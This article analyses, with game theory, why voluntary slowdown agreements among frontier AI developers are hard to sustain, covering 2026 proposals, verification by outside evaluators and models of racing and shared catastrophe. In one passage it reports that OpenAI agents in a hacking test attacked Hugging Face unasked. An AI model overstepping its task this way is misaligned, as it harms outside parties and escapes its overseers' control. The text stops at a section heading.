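# Why voluntary agreements among rival AI developers are hard to sustain

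## What rival AI developers would agree to, and why the agreement must enforce itself

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The few such companies compete for customers, capital and researchers, and during 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. One remedy would be an agreement in which each company slows down because the others do. By December 2026 the companies had exchanged proposals and praise but had not agreed on a common limit. Economists have seen the same difficulty in fishing fleets and oil cartels, where every member may want the limit and still do better by breaking it.

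Who would have to sign depends on which companies count as leading developers. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind) and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI. Longer lists add Meta. These five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on outside evaluation, according to UA.News, in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are rivals too, but the American companies' proposals mostly leave them to talks between governments.

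### The puzzle of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for it, rather than asking their employers to slow down. Their reason was that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

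Two months later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons why his own view had hardened. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to do. He proposed three steps:

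1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

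Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two need partners.

Support came within days. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". Business Standard reported that he tied it to his own plan for an industry body that would test models before release and could one day coordinate a slowdown.

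These men endorsed the same general direction, but it is less clear that they endorsed the same commitment. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker commitment than the one Amodei wants. Developers can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so withholding releases does little about the first of his two worries. Outside the group, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be writing the rules for everyone, as the Associated Press reported in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

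The July letter makes a weaker claim than the common one that the companies cannot slow down alone, and events since then support the letter's version. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, relays Amodei's argument that the delay is long when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

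A company can slow down alone, but it cannot make its rivals slow down too. If it does slow down, it bears all the disadvantages of the delay while much of the danger remains.

### Four promises and how to break them

"Pacing" can mean several different promises, and a developer could cheat on each in a different way. The promises below mostly come from proposals that the companies made in 2026, but the breaches are invented.

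Anthropic adopted a small limit on its own speed in November: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Suppose two companies both signed the 14-day rule. One finishes a model on 1 March, and on 5 March its engineers have the model design experiments for its successor and log the work as safety research, which the rule exempts. Rivals would struggle to catch this because the company itself decides which work counts as safety research, as a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out.

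Rival developers could agree to have their models tested before release. Hassabis would have a standards body do the testing, while Musk has suggested that competitors examine one another's models. A company could break the agreement by giving testers an early version, training it for another month, and releasing the stronger model under the same name. Its paperwork might not reveal the switch. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game.

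**A pause at a danger threshold.** In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before their models pass successive levels of capability. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways. A company whose model has crossed the agreed threshold could therefore defect by switching to a method that puts the score just short of it and continuing to train.

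**A minimum share of resources for safety.** A company might promise to devote at least 20 of every 100 units of computing power to safety research. It could then label 8 units of ordinary product work "reliability research" and report 20 units while using only 12 for safety. None of the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November sets a minimum share. The closest proposal is a legal cap on the computing power used to raise capabilities, which is one of two forms his fifth principle could take. He prefers the other, which would forbid training and using models above a set level of capability until the right safeguards are in place.

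All four breaches are defection, which means breaking an agreement, or racing while others hold back, for private gain. Racing means developing as fast as a company can at the expense of safety work or caution. Calling a breach defection does not imply a bad motive, since a manager who relabels a project may sincerely believe that her company is the most careful and should be in the lead.

### Two bakeries on one street

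Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a few terms for this problem. For example, two bakers on the same street both open on Sundays. Both would like the day off, and if both closed, most of their Sunday customers would buy bread on Saturday instead, so they informally agree to close.

A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to one party, with everything that party cares about counted in. For the bakers that means the week's profit and also the rest. Give the outcomes these values, with the first baker's payoff written first:

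| | Second baker closes | Second baker opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First baker closes** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **First baker opens** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

A *best response is* the choice that leaves a party best off, given what the other does. If the second baker closes, the first gets 10 by closing and 13 by opening, since his is then the only bakery open on the street. If the second baker opens, the first gets 5 by closing and 8 by opening. His best response is to open in either case, and the same is true for the second baker.

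A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both bakers to open, which gives each of them 8. A baker who closed alone would drop to 5. The outcome they agreed on, in which both close and each gets 10, is not an equilibrium, because either baker could get 13 by opening alone.

The last term is *externality*, an effect of one party's choice that falls on someone else and that the chooser has no reason of his own to count. The baker who breaks the deal gains 3 and his neighbour loses 5, so together they are 2 worse off, but neither baker's accounts show that combined loss. In AI development, those affected include the public, who would bear much of the harm from a badly controlled model.

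The handshake doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table, which is the problem with such promises. Suppose the town council fines any baker who opens on a Sunday, and the fine lowers that baker's payoff by 4. A baker whose neighbour closes now gets 9 from opening and 10 from closing, and if the neighbour opens, the payoffs are 4 and 5. Closing is better either way, so both bakers close without having to trust each other.

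Without the council, something else must make a baker who cheats lose more than 3. Regular customers might think less of him, or his neighbour might open the following Sunday and every Sunday after that. If the expected loss from such reactions exceeds the gain from cheating, the agreement is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest. If the expected loss is too small, the agreement lasts only as long as the parties' goodwill.

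Rival AI developers are, for now, in the position of the town without a council, because no regulator holds them to a shared limit on speed. Competition law also makes some forms of agreement among them risky even to write down. A promise between them therefore has to hold even though any company's board can ask at any time whether the company would do better by quietly breaking it. Martin thinks the companies see themselves much as the bakers would, each unwilling to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. But their seeing it this way does not prove that their payoffs have this shape. A company that gives enough weight to avoiding disaster might prefer restraint even while a rival races.

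Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that restraint can benefit a company commercially. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. In the table's terms, recruits lower the payoff from carelessness and do part of the council's work. The mechanism seems real for visible practices that require little sacrifice, but it is unclear whether it would persuade a company to give up months of progress. thezvi also objects that Anthropic races towards more powerful systems in order to lead on safety, so its rivals feel pressure to copy its racing as well as its safety practices.

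### What rivals can see

AI developers cannot see into each other's data centres, and they cannot punish a breach they don't know about. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. It said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

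The six-week delay shows how far off that is. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. It still argues that some delay did occur, because the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on securities law, which is an outside enforcer.

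Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill the gap, and they are the part of the September plan that has progressed furthest. In October Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

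A rival may not learn much this way. On 5 November METR published a separate study, begun before the evaluators moved in, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Yet Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, printed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, but it poses a problem for any agreement built on verification, because the evidence that would reassure a competitor may also help it catch up.

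The second step has barely begun. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, NDTV Profit reported. On the same day, Amodei brought Congress a proposal for licensed auditors and a regulator that could block the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI asked for industry-wide standards but, UA.News noted, did not propose a role for government or a penalty for breaking them. If a company agreed to standards on those terms and then broke them, the only consequence would be its rivals' reaction if they found out.

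## The payoffs: prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken

The two bakers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*: each does better by opening, whatever his neighbour does, but both would rather close together than open together. People often describe AI developers in the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, explains that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

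Unlike a baker who opens on a Sunday, an AI developer that races might endanger everyone, including itself, and that danger changes the payoffs. Depending on how large the danger is, two developers competing for the same prize may be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a different game, and an agreement is much easier to sustain in some of those other games.

### Two firms and a prize of 100

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can either race or hold back. (Real developers can choose among many speeds, and some models include this, but two options are enough here.) If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If one races alone, its haste causes a disaster with probability q₁, leaving both firms with nothing. If there is no disaster, the racer wins with probability 0.8, so it expects 80(1 − q₁) and its rival expects 20(1 − q₁). If both race, the probability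 of disaster is q₂ and their chances of winning are otherwise even, so each expects 50(1 − q₂).

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. The table gives one firm's payoffs, and the other firm's are the same with the roles swapped.

| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = 0.2, q₂ = 0.3 | 64 | 50 | 35 | 16 | Prisoner's dilemma |
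| q₁ = 0.5, q₂ = 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 10 | Assurance game |
| q₁ = 0.2, q₂ = 0.9 | 64 | 50 | 5 | 16 | Chicken |
| q₁ = 0.2, q₂ = 0.3, and holding back costs 20 | 64 | 30 | 35 | −4 | Deadlock |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is *dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm that races expects 64 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 35 instead of 16 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race and expect 35 each, although both could have had 50 if they had held back. More trust would not help, because a firm that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 14 by racing.

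In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, a firm does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back too. Racing alone is now so dangerous that it brings a firm only 40, less than the 50 it gets if both hold back. But if its rival races, racing brings 20 and holding back brings 10. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

*Chicken* is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here the danger is tolerable if one firm races but nearly fatal if both do, so each firm wants to race while the other holds back. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one firm races and the other holds back. Trust encourages racing in this game, because the more a firm expects its rival to hold back, the more it expects to gain from racing. It should hold back only if it thinks its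 rival has less than a 44% chance of doing so.

Deadlock arises if a firm that holds back loses sales or investors even when its rival also holds back. If that loss lowers the payoff by 20, mutual restraint is worth 30 and mutual racing 35, so neither firm wants the agreement. A company in this position that praises a joint slowdown is either being polite or hoping that others will slow down.

Two comparisons separate the first three games. A firm does better by racing past a restrained rival as long as q₁ is below 0.375, where 80(1 − q₁) equals 50. It does better by joining a rival who is already racing as long as q₂ is below 0.6 + 0.4q₁. The danger from a *single* racer therefore determines whether the firms face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. If people come to see an all-out race as more dangerous than they had thought, but a lone racer as no more dangerous than before, the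 firms move towards chicken.

The example also makes the generous assumption that a disaster is no worse than losing the race, since both are worth nothing. If a disaster instead counts as −100, and the risks are again the 0.2 and 0.3 that gave a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 44, racing together 5 and holding back alone −4, while mutual restraint is still worth 50. The same probabilities now produce an assurance game because the firms mind the disaster more.

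### How sure a firm has to be

A self-enforcing agreement can fail even in an assurance game. If q₁ = 0.4 and q₂ = 0.5, a firm gets 50 when both hold back and 48 when it races alone, so it slightly prefers restraint if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 25 by racing too and 12 by holding back.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Then holding back is worth 50p + 12(1 − p), and racing is worth 48p + 25(1 − p). Holding back is better when 2p > 13(1 − p), or when p is above 13/15 (about 87%).

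A firm that is 80% sure its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though it would prefer that both held back. It loses 13 if it trusts the rival wrongly, but only 2 if it distrusts the rival wrongly. The rival can make the same calculation, in which case both race and each expects 25. With the higher risks in the table, 0.5 and 0.6, the firm would lose 10 from either mistake, so it needs to be only 50% sure of its rival to hold back.

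Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out this calculation in general form in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, even if it competes in every other way. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table below starts with the firm that needs 87% confidence and improves each of its payoffs by 5, one at a time.

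| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm grows surer that its rival will hold back | Still 87%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth 55, up from 50 | 65% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone is worth 17, up from 12 | 80% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth 43, down from 48 | 65% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth 20, down from 25 | 80% |

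OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives examples from other industries. A manufacturer gains little by departing from the USB connector standard, because its product would not fit most devices (low advantage). Electronics makers who switched to lead-free solder under a European Union directive had little to fear from a rival that did not switch, because the rival could not sell its products in the EU (low exposure). After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (shared downside).

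These examples are less encouraging for AI than they appear. The solder rule is a law. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear inspectorate may have done well because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. Only the USB standard lasts without enforcement, because a connector that nobody else uses is nearly worthless. A more capable AI model would still find customers even if its developer had skipped some safety work.

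Of the five factors, trust is the only one that doesn't change the payoffs, so it can sustain restraint in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma with payoffs of 64, 50, 35 and 16, racing must first become less attractive, and a penalty of 15 on any firm that races would be just enough. Racing alone would then yield 49, compared with 50 for mutual restraint, and each firm would need to be 80% sure that the other would hold back. A modest penalty combined with a fair amount of trust might therefore sustain an agreement when neither would be enough alone.

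Askell and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse among close front-runners, because a company that stops cooperating has more to gain when a small lead puts it in front. American frontier developers are this close, rarely more than a few months apart.

### Who thinks it is which game

Axios's explanation that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone fits an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both a firm does worst when it holds back while its rival races. A company that knew all the others had stopped would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but would stop too in an assurance game. Most of what the heads of laboratories said in 2026 implies that they would stop. These statements are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains if the others stop and so has reason to say the same thing.

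Some researchers do argue for the prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy, one of which is that defection pays more whatever the others do, and concludes that AI development meets them all. His starting point is a puzzle: researchers warn of catastrophe and development speeds up anyway. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth and each side sabotages the other instead. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.)

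The fact that developers are racing does not show that racing benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies get one. Whether a city should want the biggest horse depends on what is inside it. She thinks the confusion is harmful because people who believe that everyone is bound to race give up on coordination. Dasdan's puzzle has the same weakness, because two firms in an assurance game would also speed up despite the warnings if they distrusted each other.

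Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They think the dangers of racing are so extreme that each state should prefer to hold back if the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in two steps in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the view they reject, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. First they argue that racing carries more risks than its supporters admit, and cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Then they argue that whoever reaches AGI first may not be able to dominate the others, and cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, so a state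 no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, however, and they decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, a certainty they consider unrealistic.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and x is the chance that a country on the baseline programme comes first when the other accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game with two equilibria, like the assurance game, if it is smaller. For example,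 if first place is worth 100, second place 20, and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone, before the shared cost, is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 15 and a coordination game if it is 30.

Chicken cannot occur in this model, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues say later work might change that assumption. It matters for AI companies because something is plausibly more likely to go badly wrong with two rushed projects than with one.

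By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the disaster makes no difference, because a catastrophe that strikes everyone cancels out when each side compares its options, and both then race for fear of coming second. This is right about a firm whose rival is already racing, if one more racer adds little danger. In the two-firm example, with q₁ and q₂ both equal to q, that firm compares 50(1 − q) with 20(1 − q) and should race however large q is, unless disaster is certain. But if its rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from zero to q, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. The argument is therefore strongest where people have already given up on an agreement.

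Nearly all of this work is about states. A company that loses the race may go bankrupt but is very unlikely to suffer military defeat, so restraint should be less frightening for a company than for a state. But a company also can't lose more than it owns in a disaster, and Askell and colleagues point out that this may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

### The August 2026 essay and its critics

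The case against calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma reached a wider audience in August 2026 through *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher. It applies the argument to companies as well as countries. Its targets include Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be unstable because a few months' delay could mean being left behind for good. It also criticizes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country without AGI cannot retaliate once a rival has built one in secret, so restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

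In the essay's model, each side gets 0 if nobody builds a superintelligence. If one side builds it and keeps control, the builder gets W and the other side gets −W. With probability d the builder loses control, and both sides get −D. A side that builds alone therefore expects (1 − d)W − dD. If that is more than 0, which means d is below W/(W + D), building is tempting and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than 0, each side would rather that nobody built, and the game is an assurance game.

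Ash's 50% threshold is correct if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the race becomes an assurance game at a 10% risk of doom. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that it is not zero. If they also think doom is far worse than winning is good, then by their own estimates most of them are in an assurance game.

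One reader objected that W might be as large as D, since the winner could shape the whole future, and added that fast progress could let an individual live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The author answered that most people in power don't think about life extension, but granted that the heads of laboratories very well might. A larger W makes racing alone more tempting, so this concession matters more for an agreement between companies than for one between governments. The same reader doubted that losing would be so bad, since the winners may share many of the losers' values. The author replied that milder losses can produce a deadlock when the risk is very low but do not move the switching point.

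Another reader proposed a game in which any attempt to build ruins everyone, so nobody has reason to start. In the essay's model, the reason to start disappears only if doom is certain. The author conceded that it could disappear at lower risks if the loser's AI could also escape control, because a second project would then add its own danger.

The essay is convincing on the narrow question of which game the payoffs make, but cooperation in an assurance game just past the switching point is barely easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk of doom is 11%. By the same calculation as before, each side should hold back only if it is about 90% sure the other will too. At a risk of 20%, the figure drops to 44%.

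How bad it is to lose also matters here. The essay is right that this never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but at a risk of 11%, making a loss twice as bad raises the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 90% to 93%. Ash's worry about a secret project is still a reason to doubt the rival. The essay partly acknowledges this when it calls verification and assurance the hard part.

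### When two firms disagree about the danger

The discussion so far has assumed that both firms view the risks the same way. Abraham and colleagues assume the same of the countries they consider, but AI developers disagree about the risks, and this can put two firms in different games at the same time.

Suppose a bold firm believes that the risks are 0.2 and 0.3, and a cautious one believes that they are 0.5 and 0.6. The bold firm sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The cautious firm sees an assurance game and would hold back if its rival did. But it knows what its rival believes, so it expects the rival to race. Its payoff is then 20 from racing and 10 from holding back, so it races too, even though it thinks the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. An observer who saw only the firms' behaviour could not tell which one was cautious.

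A still more cautious firm, which puts the risks at 0.5 and 0.9, would hold back whatever its rival did, because joining the race would bring it 5 and staying out 10. The bold firm could then race alone, with an expected payoff of 64. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation between states, which it calls subversion: the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. In that model, a gap in capability causes the subversion. The researchers expect differences in belief to matter, but leave them to future work.

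Firms that only suspect a disagreement can also end up racing. Suppose that two firms both put the risks at 0.4 and 0.5, so that each needs to be 87% sure of the other. If each thinks there is a one in five chance that its rival is the bold kind, neither can be more than 80% sure. Both then race and the agreement fails, even though neither would gain by cheating if the other complied. Personal distrust among the people who run the laboratories would make such suspicions harder to dispel.

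Askell and colleagues explain how one company's underestimate of the risk can discourage others from cooperating. The company sees less to lose by breaking an agreement. More careful companies notice this and expect it not to reciprocate their restraint, and they also fear more harm if it gets ahead. The first recommendation is therefore to promote accurate beliefs about the dangers and to make it widely known that companies share the concern.

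Evidence can change the bold firm's preferences in a way that promises can't. If the firm raised its estimate of the risk from racing alone from 20% to more than 37.5%, it would begin to prefer mutual restraint. At 40%, it would still want to be very sure that its rival would also show restraint, and the cautious firm would have to find out that the bold one had changed its mind. The companies hold most of the relevant evidence, and as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study showed, they may be reluctant to let a competitor see it.

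## Why each developer runs more risk than the group would choose

Developers that agree completely about the danger can still go faster than any of them would like. The two-firm examples gave each firm only two speeds, so they could not show how much faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that choose from a continuous range of speeds, and compares the result with the single speed that would be best for them as a group. In the model, developers that race finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster, while the best shared speed would take 69 months and reduce that chance to 6%.

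### Three developers and a shared danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Every developer has the same computing power, which doubles every six months. Each developer always devotes 5% of that power to safety research and splits the rest between serving customers and capability research. It chooses only the share that goes to capability research, and that share stays fixed throughout the period.

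A larger share shortens the takeoff, but less than proportionally, because the amount of hardware keeps growing whatever share the developer chooses. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens an 18-month takeoff by only about four months.

Suppose that each of three developers has an ordinary business worth 100 at the finish, and that one of them also wins a commercial prize of 300. Only the ratio between these two values matters. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all are level. A disaster at any one developer wipes out all three businesses and the prize.

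The danger is a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which disaster strikes if it has not already struck. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month totals 12% over a year, which means an 11% chance of disaster.

Delay raises the total risk because the developers spend longer with each dangerous model, but it also lowers it because they learn more about safety before they build the next one. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later stage. Starting from racing speed, if all three developers take a month longer, the extra knowledge lowers the total by 10.8 percentage points and the extra exposure raises it by 2.6, a net reduction of a little over 8 points. Each further month reduces the total by less, so at some point another month is no longer worth the wait, and a developer deciding alone reaches that point much sooner than the group would.

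### What a month's delay costs and saves

A developer that is level with its two rivals and considering finishing a month later has 200 at stake, counting its business and its one-in-three chance of the prize. The three developers together have 600 at stake. Each percentage point of hazard that the delay removes is therefore worth 2 to this developer and 6 to the group.

If we leave aside the race for the prize for now, the month's delay costs the developer only the wait for its money, which Gan sets at 0.25% of its stake, or 0.5. The group would want the developer to wait if that removed at least 0.083 points of hazard, since 6 × 0.083 is 0.5. The developer itself would wait only if that removed at least 0.25 points, three times as much, because two-thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals. Gan calls this the *hazard externality*.

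When there is also a prize, finishing a month later lowers the developer's chance of winning it by 1.7 percentage points, an expected loss of 5. Its rivals gain that 5, so the group loses nothing from the shift. But the developer's own loss from waiting rises from 0.5 to 5.5, so it will wait only if the delay removes at least 2.75 percentage points of hazard.

A common rule would delay all three developers at once and so remove three times as much hazard as one developer's delay. Multiplying by three gives the saving that each kind of decision requires:

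- Under a common rule, the developers accept another month if it saves at least r.
- A racing developer accepts another month only if the saving would be at least Nr + k(N − 1)p.

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The sensitivity k measures how much arriving early helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by eᵏ. Finally, p is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake, in this case 300 out of 600.

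The last term comes from the prize. When all developers are level, a month's lead raises a developer's chance of winning by k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the developer's stake gives k(N − 1)p/N, and multiplying by N puts it on the same scale as the common rule.

With three developers, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and p = 0.5, the common rule requires a saving of 0.25% a month, while a racing developer requires 8.25%. The 8.25% is the sum of 0.25% for the wait, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest over the prize.

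*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the same externality in a race between two players. Each player counts only its own loss from a disaster, D, although the two together lose 2D. One remedy the paper proposes is to make players liable for 2D. Nobody could collect after a disaster that ruined everyone, so the threat of liability would have to deter companies beforehand, and no company can be made to pay more than it owns.

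### How much slower the group would go

Gan calculates where developers would stop slowing down with both forces, with only one of them, and under a common rule. His formula for the finishing date also gives the 37 months in the second row.

| | Monthly saving required | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
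| Contest, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a research share of 0.06% eventually supports a great deal of research, because computing power that doubles every six months grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. An agreement that allows less delay does much less good. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best common share would be 7.7%, and the chance of disaster would still be 47%.

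The common rule is the best one for the developers, who count only their own stakes. They ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else and the benefits customers would miss during the delay.

Gan reports that removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but only if it is removed first. The chance of disaster then falls from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points in the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a developer that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, which is a fairer summary than 90%.

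Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that above a certain market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

### When only one developer slows down

If one developer adopts the 0.06% share by itself, its two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. A developer that goes down only to 10% by itself achieves a similar proportion, 30%, of the improvement from a common limit of 10%.

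The rivals slow down only because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize and therefore more to lose in a disaster. With three developers, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's ordinary business. If it is worth less, they speed up. The prize of 300 is exactly at this threshold.

The developer that slows down makes the world safer but ends up worse off, while its rivals benefit. Its chance of winning drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. Under Gan's payoff formula, the value of its position falls from 48 when all three race to 38, while the value of each rival's position rises from 48 to about 100.

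If each of the three developers can choose only between the racing share of 50% and the common share of 0.06%, the same formula gives a developer whose rivals both hold back a payoff of 224 for racing and 159 for holding back. If one rival races, the payoffs are 92 and 54, and if both race, they are 48 and 34. Racing is better in every case, yet each developer gets less when all race (48) than when all hold back (159), so this is a prisoner's dilemma with three players.

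This is a prisoner's dilemma even though a lone racer runs a 40% risk of disaster. In the two-firm example, a 37.5% risk was enough to make racing alone unattractive, but the lone racer's expected prize rose only from 50 to 80. Here it nearly doubles, from 200 to 387. The risk needed to deter a developer therefore depends on how much it can win by being first.

Anthropic's six-week delay was a far smaller step than any of these. By Gan's formulas, a delay of that length during the takeoff would reduce the chance of disaster by about one percentage point and the developer's chance of winning by about two points.

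### Safer methods and faster racing

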